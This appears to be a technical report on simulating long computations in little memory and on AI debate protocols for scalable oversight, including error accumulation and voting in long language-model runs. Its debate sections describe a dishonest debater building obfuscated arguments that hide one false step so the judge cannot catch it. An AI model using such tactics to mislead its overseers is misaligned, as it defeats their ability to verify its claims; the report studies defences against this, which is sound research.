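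Suppose a computation is divided into five stretches. Stretch 2 needs the result of 1, stretch 3 needs 1 and 2, stretch 4 needs 2 and 3, and stretch 5 needs 1 and 4. A worker who keeps the first result until the end has four results in memory when she finishes stretch 4. If she discards the first result after stretch 3 and recomputes it just before stretch 5, she never has more than three. She saves a quarter of the memory by doing six stretches of work instead of five.

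The number of pebbles needed for n stretches is at most proportional to n/log n. Multiplying by the block size gives t/log t, or about 25 billion bits for 10¹² steps, ignoring constant factors. Paul, Tarjan and Celoni soon proved that some dependency patterns need that many pebbles, so a better strategy for the game couldn't improve the bound.

### A tree of stretches

In 2025, Williams reduced the memory to about √(t log t), also for multitape machines. The construction again cuts the run into stretches, but leaves their length b to be chosen later. There are t/b stretches, and the result of each takes about b bits.

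The last stretch is the root of a tree. Each stretch calls the stretches whose results it needs, down to those that need only blank tape and pieces of the input. In the five-stretch example, stretch 5 calls 1 and 4, stretch 4 calls 2 and 3, and the whole tree has nine calls, four of them to stretch 1. Each stretch after the first needs the result of the one before it, so the tree can be t/b levels high.

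The blocks the heads visit determine which stretches depend on which, but they aren't known in advance. Williams's simulation therefore tries every possible record of the heads' movements. For each stretch, a record specifies whether each head ends by moving one block left, moving one block right or staying where it is, which takes only a few bits. Each call checks the part of the record for its own stretch and returns "fail" if the heads move differently. A failure anywhere passes up to the root, and the simulation tries the next record until it reaches the correct one, the only one that produces a verdict.

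Evaluating this tree in the ordinary way saves no memory. As in Savitch's recursion, the simulation stores the notes of all the callers on one branch. With t/b levels and about b bits at each level, the notes take about t bits. Using shorter stretches doesn't help, because the number of levels rises in proportion as the answers get shorter.

Complexity theorists had studied the general problem, called tree evaluation, partly because needing this much memory looked unavoidable. According to *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026), it seemed plausible that the memory had to be roughly the tree's height times the length of an answer, until James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way to use less.

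### Adding answers to memory that is already full

Cook and Mertz let a call work in memory that already holds other callers' data, as long as it puts the data back. For example, suppose a call has two children, and its answer is 1 if both children answer 1, and 0 otherwise. Three bits of memory, x, y and z, are all in use. The call has to add its answer to z, which means flipping z if the answer is 1 and leaving it alone otherwise. The children add their answers to x and y in the same way.

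Each child runs twice. The call looks at x and y at the start and after each of the first three additions, and flips z whenever both are 1. In this run, both children answer 1:

| Event | x | y | What happens to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| The first child adds its answer to x | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| The second child adds its answer to y | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| The first child adds its answer to x again | 1 | 1 | It flips |
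| The second child adds its answer to y again | 1 | 0 | Nothing, since the looks are over |

The call has correctly flipped z once and restored x and y to their old values. This works for any starting values. If both children answer 1, the call sees each of the four combinations of x and y once in its four looks, so z flips exactly once. If either child answers 0, each combination comes up an even number of times, so any flips cancel.

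While the first child works on x, it can use y and z as working memory, because it will restore them too. Every level of the tree can therefore use the same three bits. Each waiting caller privately stores only its place in the routine.

For longer answers, blocks of b bits replace the single bits, and a polynomial replaces the rule "both are 1". The call multiplies the old data by one factor after another, runs its children each time, and adds up the values of the polynomial. With suitable factors, the effect of the old data cancels, leaving the correct answer. Each waiting caller must store which factor it has reached, which takes about log b bits.

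If each call has d children and returns an answer of length b, the ordinary method needs memory proportional to d × b × h for a tree of height h. Cook and Mertz's method needs memory proportional to d × b + h × log(d × b), so the height is multiplied by log(d × b) instead of d × b.

### A trillion steps in under a megabyte

In Williams's tree, d is a constant and h is about t/b, so the memory is roughly b + (t/b) × log b. Longer stretches increase the first term and reduce the second. They balance when b is about √(t log t). For 10¹² steps, that gives stretches of about 6.3 million steps, and about 158,000 of them. These are the totals, ignoring constant factors:

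| Method | Memory for t steps | Memory for 10¹² steps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | t | 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes |
| Hopcroft and colleagues | t/log t | 25 billion bits, or about 3 gigabytes |
| Williams | √(t log t) | 6.3 million bits, or about 0.8 megabytes |

The memory saving matters only if the original computation uses a lot of memory. For a ring of a hundred squares, the chain of workers needs only a hundred bits and a counter. But following a ring of a billion squares for a thousand rows also takes about 10¹² updates, and a worker who passes on whole rows needs a billion bits. Williams's simulation needs a small fraction of that memory, but it must be able to reread the first row.

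Yang and colleagues proved for PENCIL that a language model summarising its own work needs a context proportional to the memory of the machine it simulates. Together, the two theorems imply that a single model could in principle carry out any t-step run of a multitape machine in a context of about √(t log t) tokens, if the input also fits.

The theorem also implies that some problems that fit in memory n need nearly n² steps on a multitape machine. Suppose such a machine could solve every problem that fits in memory n within n^1.9 steps. Williams's simulation would then solve all of them in memory only slightly above n^0.95. This contradicts an older theorem that a machine with substantially more memory can always solve more problems.

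### What the saving costs

The simulation can take time exponential in the memory it uses. Williams estimates that evaluating the polynomial for one stretch takes time exponential in b. When b is 6.3 million, 2ᵇ has about 1.9 million digits. A computer that does a billion steps per second would finish the original run in about 17 minutes, but it would not finish the simulation in any practical amount of time. Hopcroft and colleagues also say that their 1977 pebbling strategy "may be rather time consuming".

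*Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) gives a faster method that uses slightly more memory. The method runs in time polynomial in the length of the problem, but that length includes a full table of answers for every call in the tree. If the messages have b bits, each table has at least 2ᵇ entries, so for Williams's tree the method's running time is still exponential in b.

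Nor does the method shorten the critical path, since the stretches still have to happen in order and the repeated work comes on top.

The theorem also depends on a tape head moving at most one cell per step, which keeps it within two neighbouring blocks for b steps. A machine that can jump to any address could read b distant cells in b steps, so a stretch might depend on far too many earlier stretches. Williams doesn't know how to extend the result to such machines, unless the addresses they use can be computed in advance. An agent that opens whatever file it needs is more like one of these machines than like a tape machine. For circuits, where the wiring is given, *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2026) gives a space bound of √(s log s), where s is the number of gates.

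### When a reasoner handles each stretch

In theory, a reasoner could do the calculation at each node of the tree, reading the results of a few earlier stretches and returning the result of its own stretch. Williams points out that Cook and Mertz's method treats these calculations as "black boxes". A slightly weaker form of the theorem, with memory √t × log t, still holds when the machine can consult an oracle, provided each query fits in one block.

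Williams doesn't discuss people or language models, but the method looks hopeless for them in practice. It has to evaluate the polynomial at points that aren't possible messages, because the memory contains a child's answer mixed with somebody else's data. Like the supervisor who could judge the plan (1, 0) but not (5, 7), a person or model couldn't answer at those points, so the simulation would have to calculate each missing value from the answers to all the possible messages.

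If the message is a single bit, the simplest polynomial is (1 − x) × (the answer to 0) + x × (the answer to 1). At x = 5, it gives five times the answer to 1 minus four times the answer to 0, so evaluating it requires both answers from the reasoner. If a reasoner reads two messages of ten bits each, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible pairs. At fifteen minutes per answer, evaluating the polynomial at one point would take about 30 years. Storing the answers for reuse would take about ten million bits, which defeats the purpose of saving memory. For two messages of 1,000 bits each, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ pairs. The reasoner would have to answer for every pair, even though nearly all of them would describe situations that never arise in the run.

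The reasoner would also have to give exactly the same answer every time. In the one-bit example, x gets its old value back only because the first child adds the same answer twice. If the child answered 1 the first time and 0 the second, x would end at 0 instead of 1, corrupting the data of a caller the child has no information about. A language model with its randomness fixed might be consistent enough, but a person probably wouldn't be.

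Hopcroft and colleagues noticed a related difficulty with machines that guess, since a machine that repeats part of a computation may guess differently the second time. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, makes the same point about machines that toss coins, which would have to get the same results at every repetition. The paper avoids the problem by counting all the coin sequences that lead to acceptance, but the memory falls only to t/√(log t), which is about a sixth of t for 10¹² steps. The proof also relies on an unrefereed preprint from Anthropic.

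The 1977 method suits reasoners better because it never needs a polynomial. It also checks the earlier head movements before it starts a stretch, so a reasoner would see only situations that occur in the actual run. Reasoners would still have to be consistent, because the method repeats stretches. For 10¹² steps, it reduces the memory by a factor of only about 40, again ignoring constants.

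## What it costs honest debaters to check a long computation

The theorems that place debate at PSPACE, and at NEXP with cross-examination, assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. Trained models have limits, and two debaters built from the same model have about the same limits. An honest debater may therefore know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### One bad step that nobody can find

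Let N be the product of two secret primes with about 300 digits each. Alice claims that N is prime. Bob soon learns that she is wrong, because a primality test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor a number like N, and RSA encryption relies on this.

Alice defends her claim as if she had searched for factors. If N has any, at least one is no larger than the square root of N, which has about 300 digits. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Nine of these ten claims are true. Bob has to dispute one, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this until one number is left. The judge then checks whether it divides N.

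The debate is short, at about 300 rounds, but Bob wins only if he steers it to the smaller of the two primes. If he guesses, his chance is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Alice doesn't know where the bad step is either, but she can win without knowing.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the few bad steps are hidden in an argument so long that neither can find them. A judge might learn to distrust this argument, since a search through 10³⁰⁰ numbers looks nothing like a short proof. But Barnes and Christiano also had people debate physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, and it would look just like an honest one.

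The recipe works for almost any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that would be true if F were true, but is as likely to be true as false if F is false. She argues that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these subclaims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She then splits both subclaims in the same way. The true one splits into two true ones, and the false one into a true one and a false one. After 20 rounds, there are about a million subclaims, and only one of them is false.

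A judge who checks a few steps of this argument will almost certainly find them correct, just as in an honest argument. Bob can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest Bob could also say about a correct argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw in it. This requires the argument to be either short compared with the computing available or so robust that its conclusion can be wrong only if many steps are wrong. Polynomial-time debaters would let the judge decide only problems in MA, a complexity class similar to NP except that the judge may use randomness.

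Amplification has the same weakness. If H splits a question into sub-questions that M can't answer, the tree may return a wrong answer, and it can be hard to distinguish this tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a safety argument based on debate still needs.

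### Writing out every step

A commenter on *Debate update* suggested that each debater write out a complete argument first, so that the other could quote from it. One of the researchers replied that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about a protocol of this kind:

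1. Everyone agrees in advance on a procedure for answering the question. Some of its steps may ask for a human judgement.
2. Alice writes out every step of the procedure.
3. Bob carries out the procedure himself and names a step that Alice got wrong.
4. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human judgement.

If the procedure has T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs time proportional to log T times the length of one question to the human. The name "doubly efficient" refers to these two limits.

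Suppose a model drafts a contract with 10,000 passages, each of which needs an expert's approval. Checking the whole contract would take 10,000 expert judgements, but the debate takes only one, for the judge's question. The debaters still need to know what an expert would say about the other passages, and during training they predict this from what they have learned about human judgement.

Alice's trick with the ranges no longer works. If the agreed procedure is a primality test, she has to write out that test, and Bob can rerun it. If it is a search for factors, she has to write out about 10³⁰⁰ divisions.

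The need to write everything out is also the main restriction. The protocol covers only procedures that people could have checked in full, given enough time. Debate with unlimited debaters could also handle arguments too long for anyone to write down, which this protocol cannot. The debaters must also predict human judgement accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this may be too much to assume.

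The 2023 paper also has a version for judgements on which people disagree. For example, one step in a review of caffeine research might be to decide whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice says three quarters of raters would find one. The debaters then use random numbers from both sides to choose "yes" with that probability, and the procedure continues from there. If Bob thinks Alice's figure is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks a group of raters about that study.

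The size of this group depends on how sensitive the final answer is. Suppose that shifting the chance of a "yes" by at most one percentage point on every question shifts the chance that the whole procedure ends in "yes" by at most K points. The number of raters then grows in proportion to K², whatever T is, so it stays constant if K does. But with the figures in the paper's protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements. A tighter analysis might reduce this a lot, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a small number.

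### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

A different approach keeps the argument short by no longer asking Bob to find the mistake. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each subclaim is. After Bob has given a probability for Alice's first claim, each round goes as follows:

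1. Alice may bet that Bob's probability for the current claim is too high or too low.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from these new probabilities and pays Alice according to whether it bears out her bet.
5. Alice chooses the subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. The stakes rise each round, so a late bet can outweigh all the earlier ones.

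Bob knows from the primality test that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, but not which one. So he says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives every subclaim a 90% probability of being true. Suppose Alice picks a range at random and bets that Bob's 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the range contains no factor, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it does contain one. On average she gains nothing, and she can do better only if she knows something about where the factor is.

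Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because separate probabilities for each one could contradict his earlier answer. If he treated the ten subclaims as independent and gave each a 90% chance, the chance that all ten were true would be about 35%. He has already said that N is certainly not prime, so Alice could profit from the difference.

An honest Alice needs protection too. Suppose N is prime and all ten subclaims are true, but Bob claims that N is certainly not prime. He can defend this by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is completely wrong about N, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split into ten, it could be off by only one percentage point.

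The protocol is therefore guaranteed to reward honesty only if Alice's argument is stable. The stability number ρ limits how much errors in the subclaims can add up. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, even if the errors are correlated. For the ten ranges, ρ is 10.

The first version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three later co-authors found the error and corrected it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own. The two probabilities can be very different. If exactly one of ten subclaims is false, the last has a 10% chance of being false, but once we know the other nine are true, it is certainly false.

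Under the corrected theorem, if Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable at each of its d levels, she earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does. For every strategy Alice might use, Bob also has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, even if her arguments are unstable. So Alice doesn't benefit from making an unstable argument for a false claim, but a true claim may be rejected if she knows only unstable arguments for it.

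The theorem's guarantee for Bob holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a wrong answer to a particular one. The bound on Bob's effort contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and nearly 11 billion for ten. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by constructing him with the correct answers at every stage. Nobody could carry out that construction, so training would have to find him some other way.

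*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol. In a comment, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should do much to change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up. Someone suggested in reply that it should change many people's views, because obfuscated arguments now only make it harder for honest debaters to win and no longer help dishonest ones. Both points seem fair, since the protocol protects the judge from false conclusions but doesn't help an honest debater whose only argument is long and fragile.

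### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

The three co-authors who corrected the theorem then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) noticed that the stability number was already known in another field as fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights must add up to at least 1 in any set of subclaims where changing the answers would change the conclusion. The stability number, ρ, is the smallest possible total weight.

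Suppose 60 published papers bear on a claim, and everyone agrees to accept it if more than half of them are sound and support it. Alice says that 40 do. If the claim should be rejected, at most 30 of the 60 do, so at least ten of her 40 must be wrong. A weight of 1/10 on each of the 40 is therefore enough, which gives a total of ρ = 4. Bob can pick one of the 40 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim.

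If Alice says that only 31 papers support the claim, a single mistake changes the result. Each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 31, and a random choice may have only a 1 in 31 chance of finding the mistake.

The protocol sets a limit on ρ in advance. At each level, the debaters do the following:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must lead to her claim under a rule that everyone has agreed on, such as a majority vote.
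2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

After d levels, a human judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

If Alice's first claim is false, each random choice has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another false claim, so over d levels Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 60 subclaims in each split and five levels, the tree has 60⁵, or about 780 million, claims at the bottom. If ρ = 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in a single debate. Over five thousand debates, each with one human judgement, his chance of catching it is more than 99%.

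An honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, as long as she can answer every subclaim and find an argument within the limit. Bob's rule for choosing a subclaim also works against any strategy of Alice's. Li and colleagues show that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters here, meaning it is the best choice no matter what the other does. This guarantee holds for each individual question, while prover-estimator debate gives a guarantee only on average.

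If the limit on ρ is below 10, the protocol would reject Alice's ten ranges even if N were prime, and she would have to find another way to prove that N is prime. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction for questions that rest on human judgement. If every piece of evidence is a little uncertain, there is reason to doubt a conclusion that depends on all of them.

### Why random checks can't do much better

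Li and colleagues also prove that, when human judgement is a black box, no protocol can improve on ρ^d by more than a constant factor. Their proof treats Bob and the judge as one checker, who sees the whole tree of subclaims, can ask Alice anything, and can request the human verdict on any claim at the bottom of the tree.

Suppose, for example, that a conclusion requires all of n judgements to be "yes", and a checker looks at m of them. When all n are "yes", there must be at least one judgement that the checker looks at with probability no more than m/n, however it chooses. If only that judgement were "no", the conclusion would be false, but the checker would see no difference unless it looked there. So if m is much smaller than n, the checker will usually give the same verdict in both cases, and must often be wrong in one of them.

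If every split in a tree with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d judgements to be right at least 99% of the time. For the tree with ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1,004 judgements.

The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different, since otherwise one answer might settle many of them, and that the checker can learn about a judgement only by asking for it. The bound would no longer apply if the checker could examine how the judgement works, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does by rewriting a question as algebra. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement, but they leave open whether some weaker assumption might allow better protocols.

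Proofs with a single prover have the same limitation. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such proof system can efficiently handle every computation that uses an oracle, because the result may depend on every oracle answer. Three of the paper's four protocols avoid this problem by requiring that the result stay the same when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Of these three, the one that needs the fewest judgements uses a number proportional to 1/ε. The fourth doesn't require this robustness and needs only one query, but it works only if the oracle is a simple polynomial.

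### A run that is right only if every step is right

None of the papers on these protocols works out what the sensitivity bound means for a long serial run, so the derivation below is this report's own. It uses only the papers' definitions and results.

To show that a machine carried out T steps correctly, Alice can split the run into q stretches and claim that each is correct. A single false subclaim makes the claim about the whole run false, so each subclaim needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity ρ is q. The same is true when she splits a stretch again. After d levels, she reaches single steps, so q^d = T, and the cost ρ^d is also T.

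The size of the splits makes no difference. For a million steps, the possibilities include:

| Stretches in each split | Levels | Sensitivity ρ | ρ^d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

(Twenty halvings cover slightly more than a million steps.)

Stability does not reduce the work of checking. In the ring of squares example, Alice can change one square in one row and follow the rule correctly from then on. Only one of her million steps is wrong, but the final row may be completely different. A debate in which Bob chooses at random has a one in a million chance of reaching that step. To catch Alice with 99% probability, the judge would need about 4.6 million debates, each ending with a check of one step, which is more work than checking all million steps once.

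Asking more people about each step doesn't help either. It protects against an occasional slip by one of them, but it doesn't make Alice's bad step easier to find. If three people judge every step and the majority decides, a wrong step can pass only if at least two of the three judgements are wrong. Each vote therefore has a sensitivity of 1.5, and the work of checking rises from T to 1.5 × T.

The other protocols do no better when the judge or Bob has to sample the steps:

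| Protocol | What happens with T steps that all have to be right |
|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed judgements | An honest debater goes through all T steps, and the judge checks one |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying judgements | K can be as large as T, so the number of raters can grow as T² |
| Prover-estimator debate with halving | The proved bound on Bob's effort grows at least as fast as T² |
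| Sensitivity-based debate | The judge needs about T debates |
| One prover, robust computation | ε has to be below 1/T, so the number of judgements grows at least in proportion to T |

The second line is for a procedure that ends in "yes" only if T separate judgements are all "yes". If the probability of "yes" on each judgement drops slightly below 1, the probability that the procedure ends in "yes" drops by about T times as much. The third line follows from the size of the rewards. With ρ = 2, Alice gains about 1/(2T) by being honest, so Bob's errors have to be smaller than that, and his effort grows with the square of the precision he needs.

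The derivation covers one kind of argument, but other kinds may support the same conclusion. If five independent methods all gave the same final row, and everyone agreed to accept the majority's result, that vote would have a sensitivity of only 5/3. Each method might still be a long run in which every step matters, so the vote doesn't avoid the work of checking at least one of them. A shortcut can avoid that work, as when a single pattern describes the effect of a million rows. But if a run has no shortcut, the step-by-step argument may be the only one Alice has.

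### When Bob can rerun the steps

In practice, the result does little harm to debates about the ring. Bob can apply the rule himself, so he doesn't have to pick steps at random. A million rows of a hundred squares take 100 million updates, which a computer can do in about a second. He compares his rows with Alice's and names the first one that differs. The row before it is correct, so the judge only has to apply the rule once to see that Alice is wrong.

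This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which counts only questions to the black box. Checking the ring needs none, because everyone knows its rule. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate can also reduce the human judgements to one in their own setting, but that the running time stays proportional to q^d, which they consider infeasible in most cases. For a serial run, however, q^d is T, the time Alice needed to do the computation, so an honest Bob with about the same resources can do that much work too.

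Obfuscated arguments are more harmful when the tree is much larger than the computation that produced it. Alice's search for factors has 10³⁰⁰ steps, which neither she nor Bob can carry out. A run that Alice has completed, however, can't have more steps than she was able to carry out. A long computation raises the same problem only if she claims to know the result of a run that is too long for either of them.

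Checking can also be much faster than computing. Once Alice has written out the rows, a worker can check any step by looking at two neighbouring rows, without waiting for anyone else. A million workers could check the whole run in one fifteen-minute sitting, so the critical path is one call instead of a million. The total work is the same as for the chain.

Steps that rely on human judgement are harder to check. Suppose each of the million steps asks an expert to spend fifteen minutes on a question such as "Is this a fair reading of the evidence so far?" Bob can't repeat the run without asking a million questions, which would take 250,000 hours of expert time. He has the same difficulty with any other step he can't easily reproduce. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) also use the oracle for search results and camera observations, which may have changed by the time Bob looks.

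Bob can avoid asking the expert most questions by predicting the answers, but his predictions have to be very good. If he is wrong about one question in a thousand, he will disagree with about a thousand of Alice's steps even when she is honest. If she has cheated on one step, the judge may have to ask the expert about all of these to find it. That would take about 250 hours, compared with 250,000 hours for checking every step, but the theorem requires only a single judgement. And if Alice knows what kind of question Bob gets wrong, she can cheat on a question of that kind and he won't object.

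Few real tasks consist entirely of such steps. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the less precise ones. The same division could work for a long run. If 50 of the million steps need an expert and the rest follow fixed rules, Bob can rerun the rest on a computer. Even if he can't predict any of the expert's answers, checking all 50 takes only twelve and a half hours.

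## Errors that build up over many calls, and the experiments

An opposing debater can catch lies, but workers who do their best also make mistakes. Later workers can't notice these mistakes because they see only the page in front of them.

### The chance that every call is right

Suppose each call goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and mistakes are never corrected. Then T calls in a row are all right with probability (1 − ε)^T. For small ε this is close to e^(−εT), so this probability depends on εT, the expected number of mistakes.

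If the error rate ε is 1% per call, the chance that every call succeeds is about 37% for a hundred calls, 1 in 23,000 for a thousand, and 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵ for a million. A 90% chance of completing a million calls without an error requires an error rate of at most about 1 in 9.5 million per call.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to find how long a run can be before its chance of success drops to half. This run length is 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable and 693 if each is 99.9% reliable. Here a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step makes the run ten times as long, so tests with only a few steps can hide how much a model has improved.

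The exponent counts every call that the answer depends on, so a shallow tree isn't automatically safer than a chain. Combining state reports in pairs takes only 21 levels for a million instructions, but about two million calls. At an error rate of one in a million, all of these calls are right about 14% of the time, compared with 37% for the chain. (Some of the tree's mistakes would be harmless, because they would fall in rows of a report that nobody uses.)

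### Voting on every step

One remedy is to give each step to several workers and accept the majority's answer. With nine workers, the majority is wrong only if at least five make a mistake, assuming the worst case in which all the wrong answers agree. There are 126 ways to choose five workers out of nine, and at a 1% error rate the chance that any given five are the only ones to make a mistake is 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴. The majority is therefore wrong on about 1.2 steps in 100 million, and the chance of at least one wrong majority in a million steps is about 1.2%.

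| Votes per step | Chance of a wrong majority at one step | Chance of any failure in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 29% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1.2% |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.04% |

Each extra pair of votes multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by at most 4ε(1 − ε), which is about 1/25 here. Two more votes per step therefore allow a run at least 25 times as long with the same risk, so the number of votes needed per step grows only in proportion to log T. For a run of a trillion steps, 19 votes per step keep the risk below 0.1%.

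The workers have to vote at every step. If they instead ran nine separate chains of a million steps and compared only the final rows, all nine would almost certainly be wrong. Voting at every step multiplies the total work by nine but barely changes the time to finish, because the nine workers on each step can run in parallel.

Asking for more votes only when the workers disagree reduces the number of votes needed. Meyerson and colleagues sample answers until one has k more votes than any other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence where the right answer wins gives a sequence where the wrong answer wins. Since the winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead, the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one, so the right answer is that many times as likely to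 win. At 99% reliability and a lead of four votes, the ratio is 99⁴, or about 96 million, so a million steps have about a 1% chance of any failure. That chance is slightly lower than with nine votes per step, and the method uses only about 4.1 votes per step on average.

### When votes don't help

These figures assume that the workers' mistakes are independent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model of correlated mistakes. Its nine workers usually err independently at a low rate, but sometimes a shared failure gives all of them a different error rate.

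For example, suppose one step in 100,000 is so confusing that each worker gets it wrong 90% of the time. A worker's average error rate rises only from 1% to about 1.0009%, which no ordinary test would detect. But a million-step run has about ten of these steps, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong on each. The chance of finishing without a failure falls from about 99% to about 1 in 22,000. Adding voters doesn't help, because a larger group is even more likely to choose the wrong answer on those steps.

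Copies of one language model could easily share such failures. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for many agents reaching the same wrong answer by similar reasoning. The causes it lists are shared training, prompt wording and the agents' influence on each other. According to *DIANOIA* (2026), the benefit of voting can disappear in the worst case.

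Voting also requires comparable answers. Nine workers who apply the rule to a row of squares should all write the same row. But if nine workers each write a paragraph about what the evidence shows so far, probably no two paragraphs will match. Someone then has to decide which paragraphs mean the same thing, and a mistake there can make the vote give a wrong result. If such mistakes cause a wrong result at one step in a thousand, a million steps will have about a thousand wrong results, however many workers vote.

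Long calls cause a similar problem even when the answers are exact. If each call makes m moves, two votes match only if all m moves agree. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that this multiplies the computation per move by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the reliability of each move. At 99% reliability, calls of 100 moves need about 2.7 times as much computation per move as calls of one, and calls of 1,000 moves need about 23,000 times as much. Longer calls save time on hand-overs but make errors much harder to correct by voting.

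### A million moves with the strategy supplied

The million-move Towers of Hanoi run by Meyerson and colleagues suits voting well, because every step has one short correct answer. The prompt gave a fixed strategy that determined every move. The smallest disk always moves one peg clockwise, and between its moves only one legal move is available for the other disks. The researchers also chose the step size, the notation for the position, and the answer format.

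The system sampled at least three answers for each step and continued until one answer led by three votes. The researchers chose this lead after estimating the error rate on a random sample of steps. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chance of a failure somewhere in the run is about 65% with a lead of two votes and about 0.1% with a lead of three.

With three answers per step, the run needed more than 3.1 million calls. Even if every answer had been only 256 tokens, the length of the shortest in the first round, the model would have written about 800 million tokens. In general, the cost grows as T log T. More advanced reasoning models might have made fewer mistakes, but Meyerson and colleagues estimated that using them would have cost thousands of dollars more.

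An ordinary program could find the same million moves in about a second. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that good algorithms for the puzzle are well known and say they used it to measure how reliably language models can carry out a long task.

The run also shows how shared errors arise. The system discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, so it found three legal moves where the rule guarantees only one. It then repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

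If the errors had been independent, the first two answers would both have been wrong at only one or two steps in the whole run. Without the discards, this happened much more often. An earlier test had found no such steps among 10,000 chosen at random, but that sample covered less than 1% of the run, so it could easily have missed a few unusually hard steps.

The hardest step was 10,241, which needed 18 votes. The list for one peg started with disk 14 at the bottom and ended with disk 2 at the top. In the wrong answers, the model read the list from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto this peg, which is illegal. Some of these answers put disk 13 at the start of the list and others put it at the end, so the wrong votes were split between two different answers.

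A program that checked whether moves were legal would have rejected both of these answers without a vote. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) draws a related distinction, describing the system's voting as "stochastic redundancy" rather than a deterministic check. When a step follows an exact rule, a deterministic check usually takes less compute and is more reliable than voting.

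### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also supplied the whole procedure, but kept the work in a single conversation. They gave each model a dictionary of a hundred five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

Almost all of the models tested without written reasoning did the first turn nearly perfectly. But even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result, far higher than the rate on the first turn. So the error rate must have risen during the run.

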